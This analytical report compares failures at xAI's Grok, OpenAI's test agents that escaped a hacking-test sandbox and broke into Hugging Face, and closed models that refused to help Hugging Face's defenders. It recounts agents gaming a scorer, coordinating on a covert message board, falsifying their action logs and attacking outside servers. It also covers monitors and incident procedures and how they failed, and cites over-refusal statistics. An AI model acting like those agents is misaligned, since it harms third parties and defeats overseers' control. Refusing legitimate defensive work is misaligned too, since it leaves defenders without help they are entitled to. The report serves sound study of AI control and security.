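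Ofcom could not investigate how people created illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act has gaps in its coverage of chatbots. But xAI restricted the app in January after Ofcom approached the company, and later blocked UK users from making or viewing pornography there. Ofcom has so far achieved more with xAI by talking to it than through its formal investigation.

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*, and California opened its own investigation.

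The European Commission's investigation of X under the Digital Services Act was still open in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

An EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the worst of the Grok images. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban may also cover ordinary image generators if people can predictably use them to make such images and the maker has not added adequate protection.

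| Question | May 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the failure begin? | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific | 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific | Summer 2025, with a surge from late December |
| Who noticed it? | Users | xAI's staff, by its own account, though the posts were public | Victims, users and researchers |
| Who could act? | xAI | xAI | xAI and X; governments could only block or press them |
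| How long did stopping take? | Several hours | 16 hours | 11 days from 29 December to the subscriber limit and 16 to the editing block, neither of them complete |
| How long did repair take? | No more than hours for the prompt | Four days until the account returned, then more patches | Unfinished when Reuters tested the new limits |
| What stayed unrepaired? | Doubts about who made the edit and why | The meme, and a tendency to defer to Musk that a prompt only suppresses | Copies of the images, and harm to the people in them |

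### Why prompts are quick to fix and easy to break

A prompt edit needs no retraining, so one person can make it quickly and alone unless the company's rules prevent it. That made it easier for OpenAI to patch GPT-4o late on a Sunday night, and for someone to change Grok's instructions before dawn on a Wednesday. No outsider has to approve the edit, and the company doesn't have to release it to a few users first.

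A company can impose its own delays, such as requiring a second person to approve each change and running a fixed set of hostile threads through the bot before an edit goes live. In May, one employee could circumvent xAI's review process. In July, the bad text arrived through a code update, which suggests that checking only deliberate prompt edits would not have been enough. xAI needed to test the complete instructions the model would receive, wherever they came from.

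But this weakness doesn't depend on the weights being closed. If xAI had published Grok's weights, it would still have written the instructions for @grok, and the May and July failures could have happened in the same way. Open weights would have let outsiders repeat the ablations and run a better-behaved copy elsewhere, but not edit the account that people on X were reading.

### What outsiders can learn from the published prompts

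xAI deserves some credit here. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published no system prompts for their leading systems. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, but those did not apply to its API. xAI's public repository covered several Grok products and included text that the company inserts ahead of requests sent through its API.

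Because xAI published Grok's instructions in the repository, outsiders could point to problematic lines. Reporters found the "politically incorrect" line within days of its appearance. In January 2026, journalists found rules that forbade any help with child sexual abuse material but also told Grok to "assume good intent" when users requested images of young women. The rules added that the words "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily imply someone underage. xAI had last updated the rules two months earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*.

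But readers of the repository can't tell whether it is complete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI blamed for the July posts, appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he suggested making it update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would greatly reduce forgotten updates, but outsiders would still have to trust that the system published everything the model received.

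Outsiders also cannot establish which line of the prompt caused a failure. The advice to "assume good intent" plausibly contributed to the January images, but only xAI can test this properly, by removing the line from the live system and leaving the image generator and filters unchanged. X spoke of "technological measures" on 14 January, which might mean a new prompt, a classifier or something else. Riana Pfefferkorn, whom PBS interviewed about the images, said she had no visibility into Grok's internal safety systems.

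xAI invited the public to comment on its prompts, but only xAI can change them.

### A stubborn model or a slow company

The May and July failures mostly reflect badly on the company. Once xAI acted, it could stop both quickly, and it traced both to text that it could delete. But it failed to keep bad text out, even after promising extra checks and constant monitoring. Grok 4's deference to Musk is the best evidence of a fault in the model itself, though xAI called even that problem mitigated after adding a line to the prompt.

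The January case is less simple. Pfefferkorn said that effective safeguards against unwanted images are difficult to build because users keep finding ways around them. A filter has to allow a swimwear advertisement but block a picture of a classmate in the same bikini. Vergnolle also cites accusations that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material. If the accusations are true, part of the fault is in the model's weights, and editing the instructions will not remove it.

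But the difficulty doesn't excuse the delay, because xAI could have switched image editing off while it worked on a better filter. It showed it could do this on 9 January, when it removed the feature for non-paying users on X. Downing Street complained that this turned unlawful images into "a premium service", but also said it proved X could move quickly when it wanted to. Too few staff probably made matters worse. Vergnolle cites internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

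So Grok looks like a correctable model with a slow and careless operator. That is a weak defence of closed models, because the people in the pictures couldn't replace the operator. For them, a company that would not act for 11 days was about as bad as a model that nobody could fix. The argument that closed models leave outsiders without control is therefore stronger for Grok than for GPT-4o, because OpenAI wanted to repair GPT-4o's fault as soon as it understood the problem.

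Still, outsiders could put pressure on X. The subscriber limit came four days after Ofcom first wrote to X, and the editing block came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Between December 2025 and March 2026, 181 websites offering to undress people in photographs together drew more than 40 million visitors a month, according to research that 444 cites. Some of those sites probably run open-weight image models, and closing such a site leaves its operator free to set up the same model at another address.

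## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

Grok misbehaved in public, where xAI was almost certain to notice. In July 2026, OpenAI had a failure that began inside its own laboratory, where no user could see it. During a test of hacking ability, hundreds of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had made the models, was running them on its own computers and held the logs. Few developers will ever be better placed to stop a model, yet OpenAI only began to shut the agents down eight and a half days after they first stole secrets from Hugging Face.

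The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access. But the agents needed to install software, which they could do through Artifactory, an internal server with an outside connection. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

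### Six weeks of warnings

In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory. In the first note, an agent asked for a file that was missing from a task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents were using the server to reach the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

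On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

This was a bad decision, but a fairly understandable one. A hacking test sets off security alarms even when it is going well, so staff learn little from an alarm. They should have worried more about the message board, because OpenAI meant to keep these agents apart.

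The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory and had held administrator rights since 26 June. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked and told the server's manufacturer about the flaw. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the response did not know how significant the message board was, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff in June.

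Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

OpenAI had repaired the server but not the model. Part of the research model's training had taken place while the old message board and the unofficial internet route existed. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating and by probing their surroundings, and that both habits had grown during training. The rebuilt server therefore put a new obstacle in front of agents that had learned in training to look for ways around obstacles. When GPT-4o went wrong, by contrast, OpenAI could go back to an older model.

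### Why about 700 agents joined the attack

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

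Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. Of the 898 tasks in the test, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these are probably impossible because the weakness named in the task can't be exploited. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to find the board.

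Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without carrying out the attack. But some had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they began working together on ways to fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. In its first public statement, OpenAI had said the agents were trying to steal the solutions. The later explanation is more plausible, because many of the agents already had their flags.

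OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, and then joined in because it might help the group. One hesitated over whether it had permission until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused and left the board. So training had given the models some sense of limits, but encouragement from other agents usually overrode it. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

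These numbers are somewhat uncertain because the researchers relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and because OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details. OpenAI also limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. The dates for what OpenAI's staff knew and did therefore come almost entirely from OpenAI, though the account is embarrassing enough that the company probably didn't write it to flatter itself.

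### From break-in to shutdown

On 10 July an agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts on the public internet and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential information, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands on it. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests.

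Hugging Face cut the agents off on Monday 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected its data.

OpenAI's own alarm came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after a security tool detected unusual activity on its internal systems, which agents had begun attacking. The alarm did not concern Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between the alarm and that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

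On 20 July responders found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI now knew that its own agents were responsible. That day it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut off outside network access for this kind of work. It told the public on 21 July.

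| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
|---|---|
| Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory, 26 May | 54 days |
| Alert, after which staff let the run continue, 27 June | 22 days |
| Agents regain internet access after the restart, 8 July | Almost 12 days |
| Agents first obtain Hugging Face's secrets, 11 July | Eight and a half days |
| Alert about OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Five and a half hours |

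OpenAI acted within an afternoon once it recognized an emergency. Most of the earlier delay came from failing to recognize one, and the 22 days are the worst part of that delay because staff had the evidence. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face's investigators traced it. The investigators had already come across the name of OpenAI's server.

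Finding every copy of the research model took even longer. OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the model's family by 23 July. It stopped training and running the model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found one more version of a related model in use. Nobody could find and shut down every copy of a published model, but even on its own computers OpenAI needed ten days from the alarm to do so.

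### What Hugging Face could and could not do

Hugging Face was quicker, although it had no access to the models and did not know what they were. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort warnings, had flagged the break-in. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, 58 hours after the agents first obtained its secrets and almost six days before OpenAI's alarm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its staff used an open-weight model to analyse the attack after closed ones had refused to help.

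The comparison makes Hugging Face's response look slightly better than it was. A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the researchers could not find out why. The intrusion was therefore already weakening when Hugging Face expelled the agents. Hugging Face wasn't especially fast either. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put the time from detection to the end of the attack at two days. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the alert for this attack did not.

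Hugging Face could protect only itself, and until 20 July it didn't know whom to ask to switch the agents off. Only OpenAI could do so, which supports the claim that outsiders have no control over a closed model.

But OpenAI had this power because it was running the agents, and a company running an open-weight model on its own servers would have had the same power. If criminals had attacked Hugging Face with an open-weight model, the model's developer could not have stopped them. Hugging Face benefited from having one identifiable company at the source, even though OpenAI took a week to realise it was the source.

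### Would the missing guardrails have worked?

OpenAI deliberately switched off its production guardrails for the test. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that the test was meant to show the most the models could do. A model that refuses to hack would get a low score however skilled it is. The agents ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses for customers, and their refusals were weaker.

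In its technical report, OpenAI claimed that the production guardrails would have detected that the incident was unsafe. It gave several pieces of evidence, some stronger than others.

The first is that its classifiers would have flagged the agents' answers on ExploitGym. That is true but doesn't help much, because ExploitGym requires attacks. A classifier that blocked every attack would have prevented the break-in by making the test impossible.

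OpenAI also measured how often its models compromised systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models had the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's products. This is the best evidence because it concerns the behaviour that went wrong. However, the experiments were preliminary, and even after a hundredfold drop, some agents would still compromise systems when a company launches tens of thousands of them. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, about seven of the 700 would have remained. Seven agents would probably have achieved far less, but individual agents found the first passwords and the first way into the servers.

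OpenAI then ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on a sample of the agents' transcripts. The reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. In a product, it would have blocked those actions or asked the user for permission.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that OpenAI's current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim concerns a newer system, which OpenAI expanded after the incident. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind in July but did not run them on this test. An alert also does not stop a run by itself. The alarm on 27 June worked, and people investigated it competently but let the run continue.

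The outside researchers did not test any of this, but they found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, always in small trials. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may refer to different logs. In October, METR and Redwood also reported a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked this.

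OpenAI is probably right that its guardrails would have prevented most of this behaviour in a product, but they were off during the test and so did not protect Hugging Face. Developers have good reason to test models without guardrails, so every powerful model is likely to run without them for some time, often before anyone knows what it can do. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems in tests before release.

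For the same reason, the incident is poor evidence that the guardrails of released closed models fail. The failures were in the sandbox, the research model's training and the staff's response, and nobody jailbroke ChatGPT. A developer that planned to publish a model's weights could make the same mistakes while testing it.

### The plan of action and two pauses

OpenAI plans to strengthen the isolation of its test environments, widen monitoring, improve training and set a clearer procedure for incidents. The new training rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

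Of OpenAI's new rules, the incident procedure would have mattered most on 27 June. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting dangerous behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. This reverses the default, since staff now need a reason to let a run continue after a serious alert. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test automatically when nobody responds. An engineer could still dismiss an alert about hacking as a false alarm because the test itself involves hacking, so the procedure's effectiveness depends heavily on how strictly OpenAI defines a false alarm.

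OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused research in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let projects resume one by one. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The Hugging Face attack was part of the reason, but OpenAI had also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

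The second pause came in September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, The Straits Times reported. KQED linked the pause to a different problem in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and, after an 11-day pause, resumed training on 1 October without internet access.

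Finding these holes in a deliberate search was much better for OpenAI than learning of them from another victim, but it had already spent the summer strengthening the same defences. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, and the September findings gave those warnings some support.

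| Question | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| When did the failure begin? | By May 2026, in training | 11 July |
| Who noticed it? | An internal team in late May, and a security tool on 27 June and 19 July | Its own AI-assisted monitoring |
| Who could act? | OpenAI, without anyone's permission | Hugging Face, on its own servers only |
| How long did stopping take? | 22 days from the June alert, or five and a half hours from the July one | About two and a half days |
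| How long did repair take? | OpenAI locked the research model away and did not repair it; work on the test environments continued into autumn | At most five days to close the holes |
| What stayed unrepaired? | Agents' tendency to cheat and to get around barriers | The loss of private code and data |

OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when to start again. After reviewing past activity, it later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Most of them presumably could not have traced those actions to OpenAI on their own. Schneier asked why the authorities had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet in 1988.

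## Defenders blocked by the guardrails of closed models

When Hugging Face's security team found intruders in its systems in July 2026, it did not know that they were OpenAI's test agents or what they had taken. It had logs of more than 17,000 events, far too many to read by hand in an emergency. The team asked closed models to analyse the logs, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours.

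In this case, the guardrails blocked a defender the model should have helped, though they were probably working as designed. Most arguments about guardrails concern the harm they fail to prevent.

### Which models refused

In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had first tried leading models through commercial APIs, whose guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The disclosure did not name the models. The names came out on 27 July with Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology firm noze, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable, and says they treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. A newsletter article, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, gives the same two names. The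 disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, so the team may also have tried another company's models, but neither account identifies one.

Fable returned with stricter guardrails after the US government lifted its export controls on 30 June. The Stack quotes Anthropic as admitting that it deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless. A request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

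Hugging Face's requests looked dangerous because they contained real attack commands, the malicious code that the agents had run, and traces of the channel through which the agents controlled hacked machines. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) points out that a defender who asks how malware stays on a computer uses the same words as an attacker. CTech adds that the difference often lies in who is asking, which system they control and what authority they have. The text of a request doesn't reliably show any of this, because an attacker can also claim to be responding to an attack.

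### What GLM-5.2 did

The agents had hidden much of what they took by cutting it into chunks, scrambling the chunks with a key and compressing them. noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, while reconstructing the key recovered four times as many. The work was urgent because the investigators could not be sure of replacing the right credentials until they knew which ones the agents had.

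Hugging Face used a "quantised" copy of GLM-5.2, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. The model helped the team undo the scrambling, decode the malicious code and build a tool for reading the agents' traces. AI agents also worked through the full log to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. In a passage that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it grouped the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

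Running the model locally also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the working credentials in the logs to another company. This would have been a benefit even if Claude had complied.

Rob T. Lee, a security specialist who helped write a post-mortem on the incident, writes on the site of the training organisation SANS that the agents had left long monologues and pieces of test code throughout the logs. Some of the code looked like rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder. Even after the analysis, Hugging Face could not tell this test code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

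It's also unclear how long the refusals delayed the response. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 caused a delay, but Hugging Face gives no figure in its disclosure. Some of the earlier delay had nothing to do with guardrails. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools had detected signs of the intrusion, but the company had not given the alerts a high enough priority, so nobody connected them in time.

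Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves before they need one, and it passed its complaints on to the providers. It added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Some people who have since cited the incident have left that sentence out.

### Why a good classifier mostly blocks honest users

Suppose a closed model receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 99 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious. Because honest requests are so much more common, even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than catches.

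Reducing the error rate helps a lot, though perhaps less than one would hope:

| Share of honest requests wrongly flagged | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | About 1% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 9% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | About 50% |

The classifier may still be worth using if each of the 99 malicious requests could lead to a serious break-in, since most of the 9,999 people it inconveniences lose a few minutes.

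Investigators are blocked much more often than the average user, though. Suppose that 10,000 of the honest requests concern security work, and that the classifier flags 80% of those but only 0.2% of all other honest requests. It then blocks about 8,000 security requests and 2,000 others, which is still 1% of honest requests overall. The company sees only a 1% error rate even though the security team can't get its work done. Investigators also need a complete record. If a model reads a log in 1,000 pieces and a classifier blocks 100 of them, the missing pieces will tend to contain the most dangerous code, which investigators most need to understand.

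*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the guardrail gives each answer a risk score and blocks any answer that scores above a threshold. The company can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but the guardrail then blocks more honest users. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails. They hypothesise that any attempt to reduce missed attacks must make the system less useful in some way. This is true almost by definition for a fixed classifier, but a better classifier, or one that knows more about the user, could catch more attacks while blocking fewer honest users.

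Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose that guardrails weigh how much an answer helps attack against how much it helps defence. They argue that bans on broad topics block too many defenders and still fail when an attacker disguises a request or splits it into innocent-looking parts. Decoding malicious code already used against a company should do fairly well on their test, since it helps the company a great deal and the original attacker not at all, though it could help a second attacker copy the first.

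### How often models refuse defenders

The best measurement comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which used 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States. It found that models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for system hardening, which means closing off a computer's weaknesses before anyone attacks it, even though this is about as purely defensive as security work gets.

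The study behind these numbers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, according to Promptfoo's catalogue entry *Defensive Refusal Bias*. All three models were old by July 2026, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often Fable or Opus would refuse an investigator at that date. Newer models may understand context better, but their makers have also put stricter classifiers in front of them. There seems to be no public figure for how often those classifiers make mistakes in security work. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure the refusals they encounter, and if some teams published their results, that would help fill the gap.

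Open-weight models also refuse defenders, as Llama did in the study. GLM-5.2 happened to refuse less, and Hugging Face was running it on its own machines, so no outside classifier could block the work. If GLM-5.2 had refused, the team could have tried to retrain it or looked for a copy someone else had already altered, but a team would not want to do either during an attack.

### Complaints from people with something to sell

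Other defenders report similar problems, though many of them have a stake in the issue. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, said in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis of exploit code. He can do this only as long as Anthropic keeps the old model available.

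Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further than his company's disclosure in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He said that a company under attack can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code or have its account flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said. His business depends on open models, and he had already opposed American restrictions on them.

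Mari DeGrazia teaches a SANS course on using local models in investigations, so she benefits if investigators want to learn how. But in *When Frontier Models Say No*, she also advises them not to rely on local models alone, because closed models are usually the best available. Her advice is more persuasive because it goes against her own interest.

Cisco Talos calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty". Cisco sells security products. It is also listed as a participant in OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, so it may lose less time to refusals than most defenders.

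The problem these people describe is probably real, since their accounts agree with one another, with the measurements and with Anthropic's own description of its classifiers. But people rarely report the requests that a model answered properly, so the accounts can't show how common refusals are.

### Andrew Ng's argument

The AI researcher Andrew Ng, a prominent campaigner for open models, drew the strongest conclusion from the incident, that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), he wrote that closed developers had portrayed open models as dangerous and their own guarded models as the defence, but that a closed model had attacked Hugging Face by accident, other closed models had refused to help the victim, and an open model had helped it.

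Ng is right about the refusals. The attack is weaker evidence for his case, because it began in a test with reduced guardrails. He also compares AI to a hammer, which does good or harm depending mainly on how people use it, but the comparison fits poorly here because nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. And he infers greater safety from easier defence without accounting for how open models help attackers.

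He allows for guardrails on requests for help with self-harm, violence or clearly criminal acts. But a guardrail against crime blocked Hugging Face, because the evidence of a crime looked like an attempt to commit one.

Ng quotes David Sacks, who said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. A month earlier, Sacks had defended the order against Fable by pointing to a jailbreak, and Anthropic would have had difficulty satisfying both complaints.

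Ng's team later had a similar experience, described in his letter *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). They asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for security holes in their own program, OpenWorker. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the task to a less capable model. The team completed the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, running inside OpenWorker. The letter also promotes OpenWorker, but the refusal is still hard to defend. Anthropic now tells users that anyone may use its generally available models to find weaknesses in their own source code, and by that standard Fable should have accepted Ng's request.

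### Verified access at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun to address this problem before July by checking who the user is. Verification gives the company some of the information missing from a request's text, so it can loosen its guardrails for security professionals without loosening them for everyone.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), it admits that restrictions have "created friction for good-faith work". In April the company added more levels of access. Individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for a whole team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Those who further prove that they work in cyber defence can ask for a higher level.

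OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and can analyse a compiled program without its source code, as malware investigators constantly need to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was expanding its cyber defence programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most permissive access went first to a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Even approved users may not create malware, steal data or test systems without authorisation.

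Anthropic's free Cyber Verification Program began in April. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* divided the requests that its guardrails block into two groups. Applicants could not unlock prohibited uses, but defenders could apply to have blocks adjusted for work with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove that it is real.

Approval can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked one morning and received Anthropic's approval that afternoon. This is one case from the programme's early weeks, and a large company with many users may well wait longer.

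Both companies widened access after the attack. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme and urged other defenders to apply. Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three, beginning with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards*. Organisations that use its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any of the three, while subscribers to the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can apply for one of them, Defense Access. Anthropic acknowledges that malware analysis may still set off the classifiers for everyone else.

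### Would verified access have helped in July?

Approved access might have helped if Hugging Face had already had it, but applying during the attack would have been much less useful. Even approval within an afternoon would have taken about as long as GLM-5.2 needed for the whole analysis, and the agents had spread from one server to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Approval from Anthropic would also have solved only part of the problem, because in July its programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, one of the two models that refused.

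Some organisations use AI services under "zero data retention", which means the provider keeps no copy of what they send. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form in April, these organisations were not eligible and should contact a sales representative. OpenAI warned that they might face extra restrictions. This is understandable, because the companies can't easily check for misuse in records they don't keep. But an organisation this careful with its data is also likely to be reluctant to upload stolen passwords, so some of the most careful defenders may find verified access hardest to use.

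Approved users can still run into blocks. In an email of 2 September, Anthropic (2026) told them to report suspected mistakes through a form, and said its staff would then review the block. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier over several months, but it isn't much use to a defender responding to an active intrusion.

As Lee points out, a fallback has to be a tested model, not an exception process. Verified access should help with everyday tasks, which make up most security work. For emergencies, a company needs approval in advance and probably another model too.

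Hugging Face had an unusual advantage because working with open-weight models is its business. Most companies don't have suitable spare hardware, and Cisco Talos warns that buying it can take months. It suggests several alternatives. A company can rent capacity from a cloud provider that adds no guardrails of its own, although such capacity is often scarce. It can also keep using closed models and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model that it controls. Or an industry could pay for a shared model, but its members might all need it at once during a widespread attack. Sending refused requests to a smaller model looks the most practical for an ordinary company, as long as it has checked beforehand that the model can do the work.

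### Attackers can use GLM-5.2 too

The qualities that made GLM-5.2 useful to Hugging Face also make it useful to criminals. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs told Axios (*OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026) that leading developers can put classifiers in front of dangerous abilities, but nobody will ever be able to do this for copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

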